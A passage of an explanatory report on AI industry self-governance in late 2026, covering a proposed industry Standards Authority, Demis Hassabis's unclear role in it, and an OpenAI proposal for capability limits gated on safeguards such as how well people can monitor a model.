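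No known report gives Hassabis a role in the companies' working group, and 李 does not name him among the candidates for its senior posts. It would be odd if he were a candidate, since he chairs one of the laboratories that the Standards Authority would cover. Google must have sent somebody to the talks, but its representatives' names are not public. Hassabis may well be advising them, or speaking privately to officials and other laboratory heads, as he did for months before publishing his essay.

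It is also unclear what he thinks of the result. The companies' plan is modelled on FINRA, so it appears to keep the industry funding and technical standards he wanted, but it drops federal oversight and has no announced route to compulsory tests. He could see the Standards Authority as the voluntary first stage of his own plan, with the supervisor to follow later, or he could equally be disappointed. If he did leave the chief executive post partly to work on the watchdog, he has done most of that work in private.

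### October to December

There was no sign by early December 2026 that the Standards Authority had launched, and the latest known report on it is Stan's, from 28 September. The companies may not have abandoned it, since their target ran into early 2027 and they still had to choose leaders, settle membership and decide who would do the testing. The September accord may also have made the body less urgent, because it committed the same three companies to outside audits.

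OpenAI has continued to ask for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a post in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer that reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits would rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and more capable themselves.

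The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not decided where to set the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to help judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is closely related to pretraining loss, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan saw drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit.

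OpenAI also said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that it had lost ground to competitors as a result. Common limits would reduce that disadvantage, because every laboratory would have to stop at the same point. The limits would need an examiner that all the laboratories trusted and that had access to models still in training. Hassabis's plan did not provide for that access, and the companies have not yet decided whether their own body will examine models.
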